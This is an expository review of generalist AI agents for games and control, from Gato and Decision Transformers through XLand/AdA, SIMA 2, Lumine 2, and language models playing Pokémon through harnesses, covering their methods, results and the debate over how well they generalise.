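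## One network for many tasks: Gato, Multi-Game Decision Transformers and AdA

In May 2022, Google researchers reported a larger version of the Atari experiment that OpenAI had suggested in 2018, with 41 games for training and five held out. The same month, DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that plays Atari games, controls a robot arm and captions photographs. Both systems learned from recordings. Meanwhile, other DeepMind researchers had been training agents on huge numbers of generated tasks, hoping that the agents would learn to handle new ones.

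### Playing by predicting the next token

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, usually a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. A recording of a game is also a sequence, with a button press after each screen. Developers can turn the screens and presses into tokens and train a network to predict the next press. The network can then play the game by making the presses it predicts.

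*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how Gato's software puts text, images and actions into one sequence. Text becomes a series of numbers, each standing for one of 32,000 word pieces. An image becomes a grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. An Atari button press is already a whole number. A robot's joint positions vary continuously, so the software sorts each value into one of 1,024 bins and uses the bin's number. One step of an Atari game is a row of image patches, a separator and the number of a button. During play, Gato predicts the button, the emulator carries it out, and the software adds the new screen to the end of the sequence.

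Training reduces

−Σ m · log p(token | earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If Gato gave a probability of 0.5 to the button the expert pressed, that token adds 0.69 to the total. At 0.9, it adds only 0.11. The factor m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and other observations. Gato therefore learns what an expert would press but not what the screen will show next, so it has no explicit world model like those of MuZero and Dreamer.

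The weakness of imitation is that a network trained on mediocre play will play in a mediocre way. Reed and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert's level. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, had used another method, which was to tell the network how well each recording turned out. Before every screen they inserted the *return-to-go*, the sum of all rewards from that moment to the end:

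R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

If the player in a Breakout recording went on to score 30 more points, the number is 30, and it drops to 29 after the player breaks a brick worth one point. When the network plays, nobody knows the future score, so the user enters a target, such as an expert's score. The network predicts an action consistent with that target, and the software subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives.

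Chen and colleagues illustrated the idea with a route-finding problem in which the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal. They trained the network only on random walks, but when they prompted it with the highest possible return from each location, it produced the shortest routes.

The Decision Transformer still needed a separate network for each Atari game. Trained on 1% of DQN's recorded experience, it reached 267% of the human level in Breakout, compared with 139% for the same network without the return-to-go. In Q*bert it reached 15%, about the same as plain imitation. CQL, an established method for learning Q-values from recordings, reached 104% in that game.

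### Gato's 604 tasks

Gato has 1.18 billion parameters, which was small for a language model even in 2022. Its developers kept it small so that it could control a real robot without delays. It trained for about four days on text, captioned images and recordings of 604 control tasks. Most of the recordings came from agents that had already learned the tasks by reinforcement learning, so Gato needed no trial and error of its own, but it depended on those expert agents.

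Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for the expert, and ran it 50 times on each task. It scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. The tasks were less varied than you might expect from their number. DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D environments, supplied 254 of them, and most of those were hand-built levels that use almost the same map. These levels test different skills, such as climbing stairs or using a tool, but many differ mainly in things like lighting and wall colour.

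Sharing one network across many tasks made Gato worse at Atari. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44 of 51. In the other seven, the experts that network imitated had also been below human level. Gato's other tasks must have taken up capacity or training time that Atari needed. Reed and colleagues suggested that a larger Gato might do better, and the largest of the three sizes they tried did learn the most from the same amount of data.

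They also held out four tasks from training. These were swinging up a pole on a cart, doing an assembly task with a simulated robot arm, collecting apples in the right order in DeepMind Lab, and playing the Atari game Boxing. Ideally, Gato would have picked up a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, much as a language model continues from examples. But it could process only 1,024 tokens at once, and a single image can use more than a hundred, so its input sometimes covered only a few moments of play. In early tests on new environments, demonstrations made no significant difference to its performance.

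Reed and colleagues therefore used fine-tuning, continuing to train the weights on between one and 1,000 recorded episodes of the new task. They compared a smaller Gato trained on all the data with versions trained on only part of it, and with a network that started from random weights. On the pole and assembly tasks, training on everything worked best, followed by training only on tasks of the same family. On the apple task, training on DeepMind Lab data alone was enough to get close to the maximum score. In Boxing, the network with random weights seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data.

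The largest benefit came on a real robot. In all of Gato's earlier stacking data, the robot put a red block on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of putting a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. This is strong evidence of transfer, but only between two very similar tasks on the same robot arm.

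### Forty-one Atari games in one network

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) used only Atari games and tested transfer between them more thoroughly. They trained a network on recordings of DQN learning 41 games, from its first random moves to its best play, 4.1 billion steps in all. Because the recordings mixed good and bad play, the network had to be steered towards the good play when it acted.

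A single target score would not suit 41 different games. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer therefore predicts how likely each possible return is from the current position and then favours the higher ones, by ranking each return R according to

log P(R) + 10 · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low).

Here R_low and R_high are the ends of the range of returns, −20 and 100. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 70% to a return of 10, 29% to 40, and 1% to 70 (the numbers are invented). The adjustment changes these probabilities to about 12%, 62% and 26%. The network samples one of the three returns, most often 40, and picks an action to match, so it aims for a score that is high but still plausible.

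Across the 41 games, the network's interquartile mean score was 126% of the human level, compared with 101% for the recordings it had learned from. Networks trained on one game each still did better. Lee and colleagues had also chosen only games in which DQN clearly beat random play, which excluded Montezuma's Revenge.

Multi-Game Decision Transformers trained networks with 10, 40 and 200 million parameters, and their scores rose steadily with size, both on the training games and on new games after fine-tuning. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which the paper also tested, gained nothing from larger networks, and its larger versions did much worse on new games.

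The held-out games were Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each game on 1% of its recordings, or about 18 hours of play. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer did best in all five. Every pretrained method, including CQL, also beat a CQL network that learned the new game from scratch. The gap between the two CQL networks is good evidence that experience of other games helped. It doesn't show how much the Decision Transformer gained from that experience, because only CQL was also trained from scratch. Each network also had just one training run, and each new game required existing recordings and a new round of training.

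### XLand: generating the tasks

Recordings can cover only games that somebody has already built and played. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) argued that a shortage of different tasks was one of the main reasons agents trained by reinforcement learning did not generalise. DeepMind responded by building XLand, a 3D world in which software generates the tasks.

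An XLand task combines a landscape, a goal for each player, and the behaviour of any other players. Goals join simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something, with "and" and "or". For example, an agent might meet its goal either by holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or by seeing the opponent. The agent receives a description of its own goal and earns a reward for every moment it meets that goal.

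Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The system in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested each task before training on it, running ten episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that acted at random. It accepted the task only if the agent rarely got a high score but reliably beat the random policy, and the random policy did badly. The thresholds shifted during training as the agents improved. DeepMind trained five generations of agents this way, each starting by imitating the best agent of the previous generation.

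Agents in the last generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes. Without further training, they scored in every held-out task that a person could solve. This is a low bar, because one moment of reward in a two-minute episode was enough. More impressively, they could play versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which DeepMind had kept out of training. When Stooke and colleagues trained an agent on a new task for another 30 minutes, its score often rose sharply, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely.

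XLand's variety is limited. The controls, the physics and the kinds of object never change, and the held-out games use the same relations as the training games. In hide and seek, for instance, the seeker's whole goal is one such relation, seeing the opponent. The agents also knew their goals, so they only had to work out how to achieve them.

### AdA: learning how to learn

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, also had to discover rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a new version of XLand in which objects can react with each other. For example, if a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both might vanish and leave a purple cube. The game can hide some or all of these rules from the player.

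AdA gets several trials at each task, each 10 to 40 seconds long. The world resets after every trial, but AdA keeps its memory. Suppose it needs a purple cube and doesn't know which objects make one. In the first trial it may combine the wrong pair, which disappear and leave it unable to make the cube. In the second it tries a different pair and gets the cube, and in the third it goes straight to the right objects. Over billions of tasks, training favours policies that explore in early trials and use what they learned in later ones, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. Training stores a general method of learning in AdA's weights, which AdA uses along with its memory of what it has learned about the current task.

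AdA drew its training tasks from a pool of 25 billion. An automatic curriculum estimated how far AdA's last trial on each task fell short of what was possible, and repeatedly selected the tasks with the largest gaps. The selected tasks became more complex as AdA improved, and the finished agent did much better than one trained on tasks picked at random.

When DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks outside the training set, AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of them. DeepMind then compared AdA with people on 30 held-out tasks that its staff had written by hand. Both improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the human median, especially over the first few trials. Even 13 trials take less than nine minutes, so AdA was learning at about the speed of a person.

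This result is better evidence about the rate of improvement than about skill. Scores were measured against a version of AdA that had trained further on the same tasks, and the human players complained of lag, which may have held them back. AdA had also practised in XLand for more than a century of game time. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations were extremely rare in its training, which had taught it to investigate the kinds of surprise found in XLand.

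Larger versions of AdA adapted better only when they began by imitating a smaller trained agent. Without that start, a network with 265 million Transformer parameters did worse than one with 23 million. More varied tasks also helped, particularly for large networks. An agent trained on at most six trials per task stopped improving after about 13 trials, while one trained on up to 24 kept improving for over half an hour.

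Gato and AdA had nearly opposite strengths. Gato could switch between chatting, playing Atari and stacking blocks, but it needed more training to take on a new task, and training on one task seldom helped with another unless the two were alike. AdA could pick up a new task within minutes without any change to its weights, but only inside XLand, with the controls and physics it had trained with.

### The argument over Gato

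Gato's release started a public dispute about what remained to be done, and a Metaculus question about general AI moved around the same time. The day after the announcement, The Next Web's *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022) compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games. On this view, Gato was a collection of narrow skills held in one system. Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's developers, replied on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

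De Freitas was more careful in the rest of the thread, which The Next Web reprinted. His idea of scaling included better memory, more kinds of data, greater efficiency and greater safety, as well as larger models. He thought that solving these problems would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a new theory of how machines handle symbols.

The critics' best argument was that doing many tasks is different from learning new ones. The Next Web quoted Mike Cook, a researcher, who said that controlling a robot arm and writing a paragraph seem very different to people, but that for Gato the difference is similar to the one between English and computer code for a language model. He added that Gato couldn't easily learn another fifty tasks, though people might assume it could. Jacob Andreas of MIT drew the same distinction in MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind's new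 AI model misses what's actually cool about it* (2022). Two of de Freitas's co-authors, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, told the magazine that they preferred not to predict whether Gato was a step towards AGI.

Yann LeCun considered scale necessary but not sufficient, according to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* (2022). Machines would also have to learn how the world works by watching it, predict the effects of their actions, and break complex tasks into smaller ones, and nobody knew how to make them do all of this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the confidence of de Freitas's claim and to the field's neglect of research on human thinking. Later in 2022, Marcus argued that scaling might fail because data or computing power could run out, or because some important abilities might hardly improve with size.

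Gato's results fit neither slogan very well. The console comparison describes Boxing quite well, but it is wrong about the robot, where practice at one stacking job made another far easier to learn. De Freitas could point to steady gains with size, including on tasks outside Gato's training. When Reed and colleagues fine-tuned the three sizes of Gato to stack blocks of new shapes in simulation, the larger ones generally adapted better from fewer examples. But new shapes are a small change, and these gains didn't show whether a larger version would be better at learning a very different task, or at learning without fine-tuning. The failed demonstrations didn't settle the question of learning without fine-tuning, because the network saw only a few moments of play and had little chance to learn from them.

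### What later work found

A shared network can perform nearly as well as specialists when the tasks are related. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a later generalist for robot arms that came within about 10% of single-task experts on every family of simulated building tasks except one, even though those experts were given the exact positions of the objects and RoboCat had to rely on cameras.

Evidence that training on one task improves performance on very different ones took longer to appear. In early 2024, *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* stated that no known work had yet demonstrated transfer across domains such as text and robot control.

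Even between Atari games, the effect of training on one game first depends on which two games are involved. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) trained DQN on one game, then on another, and compared its final scores with those of a network that hadn't trained on the first game.

| First game | Second game | Score without preparation | Score with preparation |
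|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 |

Most of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs, and training first on Space Invaders halved the score in Pong. When training on the first game lasted 200 million steps instead of 10 million, the effects were only neutral or negative, possibly because a network becomes less able to learn anything new after long training.

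Training on many games works better than training on one, though it doesn't help everywhere. *MHWA* (2026) fine-tuned a multi-game Atari model on 5,000 steps of expert play from each of five held-out games. The model reached an interquartile mean of 64% of DQN's level, doing well in Pong and poorly in Robotank. *Gym-V* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that learn from images by reinforcement learning. On puzzles that need a single answer, broad training carried over to new categories, while narrow training often hurt performance on them because the agent learned a default strategy that didn't work there. Games that take many turns showed less transfer of any kind.

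The clearest test of variety comes from *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), which trained world models on between two and 20 games and tested them on five others. For a similar amount of data, a few recordings of each of 20 games usually led to better predictions than many recordings of fewer games. But the benefit appeared only after training on 1,000 steps of human play in the new game. Before that, no version predicted more than 3% of screens exactly. The experiment used one training run and a method tuned on the same five games, so its exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The overall result matches Lee and colleagues' 2022 finding that experience of other games can make a new one quicker to learn without making it playable immediately.

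Both sides of the larger dispute were partly right. Gato could not pick up new tasks by itself, as its critics recognized. But some of them also concluded that AGI was decades or even centuries away, and the failings of one small network were far too little evidence for that. Shared policies have since spread to commercial games, and Luo and colleagues describe general-purpose language models that both build games and try to work out unfamiliar ones without instructions. These models are broad largely because of scale, as de Freitas expected, but that scale came much more from text and code than from recorded button presses.

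## Agents trained on commercial video games: SIMA to Lumine 2

Gato needed a different output format for an Atari joystick than for a robot arm. Commercial PC games share a format because their developers made them for people with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. In March 2024 DeepMind introduced SIMA, an agent that plays using these devices. Google DeepMind (2024) described it as a shift from individual games towards a general agent that follows instructions. By December 2026 an agent with the same kind of interface had played through the whole main story of Cyberpunk 2077.

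### The same controls for every game

Most earlier agents, including AlphaStar, used an interface built for one game. *Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) sorts agents' actions by level. The highest level consists of commands for a particular program. Below it are operations on windows and buttons, which vary between operating systems. The lowest level has three actions: moving the mouse by a certain distance, clicking a mouse button, and pressing one or more keys.

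An agent that uses only these three actions can operate almost any PC game without new code. Developers can also combine recordings from many games into one training set, since pressing W is the same action in all of them. W usually moves the character forward and the mouse usually turns the camera, so a network that has learned these conventions in one game has less to learn in the next.

The drawback is that an agent with a keyboard and mouse has to open the menu, find the item and click on it, while a ready-made "craft" command does all of this automatically. ByteDance's researchers found that with less than 10 billion tokens of training data, their low-level actions worked no better in Minecraft than operations on windows and buttons, and that the advantage appeared only with much more data.

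Games that share the same controls still differ. Luo and colleagues point out that a goal like gathering a resource makes sense in many games, but in each one the agent has to recognise the resource and work out which controls collect it.

### SIMA and SIMA 2

The first SIMA learned over 600 skills, which it performed in response to short instructions such as "turn left" or "climb the ladder" (examples from Google DeepMind, 2025). It succeeded if it did what the user asked, regardless of the game's own score. It couldn't reply in words or reason about its actions, and it often failed when a situation or instruction was unfamiliar.

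SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, uses a small version of Google's Gemini model to play video games. Gemini receives the user's instruction, recent screens, and its own earlier reasoning and replies, but no hidden information from the game. It then writes text in a fixed format, which ordinary software converts into mouse movements, mouse clicks and presses of any of 96 keys (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025, *SIMA 2*).

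DeepMind trained SIMA 2 on three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. Most of the data was human gameplay paired with instructions. The researchers mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data, which they found crucial for keeping the model's ability to reason and hold a conversation. As a result, SIMA 2 can break a user's broad goal into steps, explain its plan and respond to pictures as well as words.

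Even in the training games, DeepMind tested SIMA 2 from saved positions that it had not trained on. Two games that it had never played provided a harder test:

- ASKA is a Viking survival game that became available in June 2024. Because it is so recent, Gemini was less likely to have read much about it.
- Minecraft is the opposite case, since the internet is full of material about it. DeepMind used 50 tasks, each with 15 different starting configurations, to see whether SIMA 2 could put Gemini's knowledge of the game into practice.

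The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 substantially narrowed the gap between the first SIMA and human players, and that it generalised well to new environments. One of these, ASKA, shares resource gathering, crafting, building and combat with the training games, which include another Viking survival game, Valheim. Success in ASKA is therefore good evidence that SIMA 2 can apply familiar skills among new menus and scenery, but weaker evidence that it can work out unfamiliar rules.

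DeepMind also let SIMA 2 practise in new environments without human recordings, so nobody had to play the new game first. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another model scored the attempts, which then became training data. SIMA 2 learned new skills this way, though through further training rather than test-time adaptation.

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system for multiple games had not succeeded. He described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode" in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

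### Game-TARS: learning when to change what you are doing

SIMA 2 learned from a handful of commercial games, while other developers tried to collect much more recorded play. ByteDance's Game-TARS, from October 2025, trained on over 20,000 hours of recorded play, along with recordings of ordinary computer use and other data. The people who made the recordings spoke their thoughts aloud, so the model could learn what they were thinking at important moments.

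Recordings at this level of detail have an awkward property. A player may hold W for several seconds, and the recording has a new step every 50 to 100 milliseconds. More than 90% of the steps therefore repeat the previous action. A network could get most of its predictions right by copying whatever it did last, without ever learning when to stop or turn. Game-TARS reduces the weight of repeated actions in training, which minimises

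−Σ ωₜ log P(aₜ | Hₜ), with ωₜ = (½)ᵏ⁻¹,

where Hₜ is everything the agent has seen and done up to that moment, and k counts how many steps in a row the action aₜ has lasted. The first press of W has a weight of 1, the next step ½ and the one after that ¼. Holding W for 20 steps then counts for just under 2 in total, instead of 20, and a sudden turn of the camera counts for 1.

ByteDance reports that Game-TARS succeeded at Minecraft tasks about twice as often as the previous best model. Game-TARS also beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on first-person shooting tests, and came close to first-time human players in 3D browser games it had not trained on.

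### NitroGen: 40,000 hours of video

People have posted enormous amounts of gameplay video online, but most of it doesn't show which buttons the player pressed. NVIDIA's NitroGen, from January 2026, learned from videos that do show this, through an overlay of a small gamepad that lights up as the player presses each button. Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, made these overlays popular.

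For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of gameplay videos with an on-screen overlay of the player's gamepad. Their software finds the gamepad by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and a network then reads the buttons and joysticks. It read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. The researchers discarded stretches in which the player did little, which left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They hid the overlay during training so that NitroGen couldn't read the inputs from it. Fifteen of the games have over 1,000 hours each, so together they make up more than a third of the data.

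NitroGen takes a single frame and predicts the next 16 gamepad actions. Showing it more frames didn't help, but in the 30 test tasks the opening screen made it fairly clear what to do, such as fighting the boss in front of you. Most tasks lasted a few minutes, and the test software paused the game while NitroGen computed its next move. NitroGen takes no instructions, so it can't pursue a goal that the screen doesn't suggest.

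To test transfer, Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on everything except one game, then fine-tuned it on a limited amount of play from that game. They did this for two games, each time comparing NitroGen with an identical network that learned the game from scratch with the same data and computing power. Training on other games first improved the success rate by 10% on average across different amounts of data, and by up to 52% on one type of task with 30 hours of play.

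These gains are relative, so a 52% improvement would take a success rate from, say, 25% to 38%. They also come after extra training on the "unseen" game, which is easy to miss. In the original abstract, Magne and colleagues wrote that NitroGen "transfers effectively to unseen games". They added "when fine-tuned" in the version published at a computer vision conference.

Without fine-tuning, NitroGen can do very badly. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) tested it on five other games, where its mean score was 0.064, compared with 0.463 for the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 and 0.473 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a general-purpose model. The comparison is a little unfair because NitroGen can't use written instructions. Still, training on 40,000 hours of play evidently didn't teach it to play every game it was given.

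### Lumine 2: whole stories

The first Lumine, from November 2025, was trained on only one game, the open-world adventure Genshin Impact. Its developers then ran it in Wuthering Waves, which has similar mechanics but a different world, without further training or changes to its prompt. *Lumine* (2025) reports that it finished the first two main missions in 107 minutes, while people new to the game took 101 on average. Wuthering Waves came out after the underlying language model's training data ended, so Lumine probably hadn't been trained on text about it. It repeatedly misread the on-screen prompt for the F key as E.

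Lumine 2 followed in December 2026, trained on over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes the agent as the first to complete the main storylines of modern big-budget games. The agent finished Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. It also finished Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion absent from its training data, and made hours of progress in more than 30 other games.

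Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, adds that the average player needs about 27.3 hours for the same story, and that 14 of the 35 games tested were new to the agent. Lumine 2 is built on an open 9-billion-parameter language model that can also interpret images. It sees five screenshots a second and acts every 200 milliseconds, a speed that a large general-purpose model would struggle to match. The agent and the game run at the same time on one consumer graphics card.

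Lumine 2 keeps the last 24 seconds of play in detail and a sparser record of the last several minutes. This is enough for a story that lasts almost 24 hours, probably in part because games like Cyberpunk 2077 display the current objective, mark the next destination on a map and save progress automatically. An agent can therefore finish the story without a record of earlier events.

Most earlier tests lasted only a few minutes, so completing the games' stories is a large advance. The completed stories are weaker evidence of reliability, because the developers published completion times but not the success rate for each game or the number of retries.

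### What carries over to an unseen game

In a 2026 study that Luo and colleagues describe, Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model, which none of these projects was designed to do. They continued training pretrained models on gameplay in 120 configurations, varying all three factors.

More data made the models better at the worlds they trained on. More varied data helped in related worlds but only slightly in distant ones. Training had two phases. The models first improved across all kinds of worlds, apparently because they were learning the interface, such as how far a mouse movement turns the camera. They then learned about particular worlds and improved only in those and similar ones.

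This helps to explain why a developer can truthfully say that an agent "generalises to unseen games" even though it would fail at many of them. The phrase covers tests that differ widely in what is new to the agent and how much help it gets. For example, Gamer, which builds on the study by Zhang and colleagues, trained heavily on Honkai: Star Rail and then attempted two held-out side quests. *Game2Player* (2026), by contrast, trained a model on adapted web games and tested it on GameWorld, a benchmark that shares no games with the training set.

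| Test | What was new | Further training on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer, two side quests | Tasks in a familiar game | None | 80.0% and 83.6% of milestones |
| Lumine 2, Phantom Liberty | An expansion to a familiar game | None | Finished the main story |
| Lumine, Wuthering Waves | A game much like the training game | None | 107 minutes, against 101 for new human players |
| Game2Player, GameWorld | A whole set of games | None | 53.1% progress, up from 30.0% before training |
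| NitroGen, held-out games | One game at a time | Yes, with recordings | 10% relative gain on average, up to 52% |

Phantom Liberty adds a new story and a new part of the city to Cyberpunk 2077, but the controls, menus and combat are mostly the same, so it is closer to a long set of new levels than to a new game. Wuthering Waves is a new game, but it was chosen because it resembles Genshin Impact. We would expect both results from the 120-configuration study, since each test world was closely related to a training world.

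Game2Player provides the best evidence here of broader transfer. After training on 307 hours of play, its model gained more than 20 points in games it had never played. A possible reason comes from the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which learning to operate games transferred most widely. The model still completed only 29.4% of GameWorld's tasks, and it's unclear how much of the gain came from better control and how much from better reasoning about unfamiliar rules.

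A smaller experiment that Luo and colleagues describe shows how quickly such transfer can reach its limits. A model learned from two or three browser games and then played two new ones. It succeeded at the first task in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts, compared with 19 and 12 for the best alternatives. Every method scored zero on the second task, which required getting further than the 100-step limit allowed. The model got much further than the alternatives in one game and slightly less far in the other.

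"Unseen" normally means that the agent's gameplay recordings didn't include the game, but the language model inside the agent may still have been trained on reviews, wikis and walkthroughs of it. DeepMind deliberately tested this kind of knowledge with Minecraft, and it could also have helped Lumine 2 in Phantom Liberty, which came out in 2023. Using it is fair, since people read guides too, but information about what a quest involves leaves the agent less to discover.

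More researchers can now run tests of this kind. In October 2026, a team that included researchers from the game company miHoYo released GameScaling, a set of eight open game-playing models ranging from 800 million to 27 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse* (2026).

### A player trained on the whole Steam library

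In the 2021 essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considered what researchers could build with the methods of 2020 and a trillion times as much computing power. One of his hypothetical systems, OmegaStar, is a vastly larger version of AlphaStar, trained on every game on Steam, the main online store for PC games.

Like OmegaStar, the agents of 2026 use a single set of weights to play many commercial games, but they are far smaller in scale. Steam sells tens of thousands of games, while Lumine 2 trained on 134 and even NitroGen on little more than 1,000. Lumine 2's developers used 256 graphics processors, a tiny fraction of the computing power in the thought experiment.

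SIMA 2, Game-TARS and Lumine 2 were also trained more cheaply than OmegaStar would be. OmegaStar would get much of its ability from an immense amount of play, while these three started from models that had already learned from text and images, and were then trained mostly to imitate people. Much of what they learned about doors, ladders and shopkeepers presumably came from outside games.

Kokotajlo was asking what such computing power would make possible, not predicting that anyone would train OmegaStar by a certain date, so Lumine 2's success and failures neither confirm nor refute the idea. The 120-configuration study gives some reason to doubt that adding more games would be enough by itself, since variety helped little in distant worlds. But the study covered far fewer games than the whole Steam library, and a collection that large would leave far fewer distant worlds.

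### Memory and learning during play

Zou says that Lumine 2's recurring failures involve remembering what it has seen and *in-context learning*, which means adapting at test time to what is in the model's input. Low-level control is no longer the main problem. If a character mentions a door code that the player needs an hour later, an agent that remembers only several minutes will have lost it unless the game records it. If an enemy is immune to swords, a person would notice after a few attempts and try something else, but an agent may keep attacking in the way that worked in its training games.

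Researchers have begun to test the first of these problems directly. FlashAdventure, a benchmark described by Luo and colleagues, uses 34 adventure games in which the player has to apply clues from one scene in a later one. The agent must both recall a clue and recognise when it has become useful.

A longer memory would still leave the problem of *continual learning*, which means learning new skills without losing old ones (catastrophic forgetting). DeepMind chose EVE Online to study it. The space game launched in 2003, and thousands of players share one universe and run its economy, alliances and wars. Moufarek and Bolton list continual learning among four abilities the game requires. The others are memory that extends far beyond what current models can take in at once, planning over months or even years, and dealing with many other players who cooperate, compete and negotiate.

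DeepMind's research programme with Fenris Creations, the developer of EVE Online, starts on an offline copy of the game with no human players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game in which players can program parts of the world and the rules can change, so an agent can't rely for long on what it learned about the game in training. DeepMind says it would consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online only once their abilities are mature.

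## General-purpose language models as players: Pokémon and Minecraft

Claude, Gemini and GPT models can play games without the training on recorded play that SIMA 2 and Lumine 2 needed. They play through a *harness*, the software that shows the model the game, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Some harnesses do little else, while others also read the map and plan the route, so you can learn little from a claim that a model "beat" a game unless you know what the harness did.

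### Playing through a harness

In a Pokémon game, the player explores a small world, catches creatures, trains them to fight, and wins eight badges before facing the final opponents. qingze's blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) describes a simple harness for Pokémon FireRed, about 800 lines of code. Each turn, the harness sends the model a screenshot and the model's own notes. The model reasons about what to do and then calls a *tool*, a command that the harness carries out. One tool presses a short sequence of buttons, and the other rewrites the notes. Every 20 turns, the model writes a summary that replaces the older screenshots and reasoning so that they don't overflow its input.

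The model's weights never change, so anything it learns about the game lasts only if it is kept in the summary or the notes. When qingze ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 this way, the model bumped into a ledge, found a way around it, and noted "ledges only crossable downward". It never got stuck at a ledge again. Notes can also mislead. In an earlier run, a small model wrote down that no direction worked, then relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

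Most harnesses give the model more help than this. They may read the player's coordinates from the game's memory, mark which tiles are walkable, or plan routes. Of nine well-known open-source Pokémon harnesses that qingze examined, only one showed the model nothing but screenshots.

### Pokémon from 2025 to 2026

David Hershey of Anthropic created Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream of Claude attempting Pokémon Red. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third gym, and Claude Opus 4 later did not beat its predecessor's total of three badges.

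Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red, in May 2025. It needed over 100,000 decisions and a lot of help. Its harness labelled the map in detail, including doors and puzzle pieces, and separate copies of Gemini with their own prompts handled navigation and boulder puzzles. The developer had also refined the instructions until they specified when to cross water. GPT-5.1 later finished Pokémon Crystal in 108 hours, while Gemini 3 Pro took about 424. Nobody had run the two models in the same harness, so the gap doesn't show which plays better. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the Claude stream the best test of the underlying models because similar projects gave their models much more help.

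Claude got stuck on oddly specific obstacles. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, another LessWrong post, Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building, Silph Co., because it treated items on the ground as worthless, and the key it needed was one of them. It then spent 112,000 steps in a mansion where it couldn't work out which switches moved which barriers. Opus 4.6 got through both buildings far faster and reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps. It then stayed there for months because it couldn't find the floor switches it had to push boulders onto.

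The post attributes the problem to poor vision. A commenter who had watched the run disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 could see the odd-looking tile but often dismissed it as decoration. At one point the model had recorded what a switch looked like, but it later deleted the note while cleaning up its memory. If the commenter is right, better vision would have solved only part of the problem.

Opus 4.7 saw the switches and finished the game in May 2026, though it still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing one boulder to the left. It was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches Dig early on. Earlier Claude models had used that move to escape from caves, which reset the puzzles they had half solved.

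The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence (2026), puts the whole run at about 112,000 steps. The LessWrong post gives the same figure for Opus 4.5's time in the mansion, so one of them could be a mix-up. Step counts are also a poor measure of progress, because Opus 4.7 could queue more button presses per step than earlier models.

In June, Fable 5 finished FireRed, a remake of Red, in about 50 hours of play, while qingze estimates that a person needs about 25. Anthropic says the model used only raw screenshots.

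| Run | Help from the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red, 2025 | Game-state text, a navigation tool, a second Claude as critic | Three badges |
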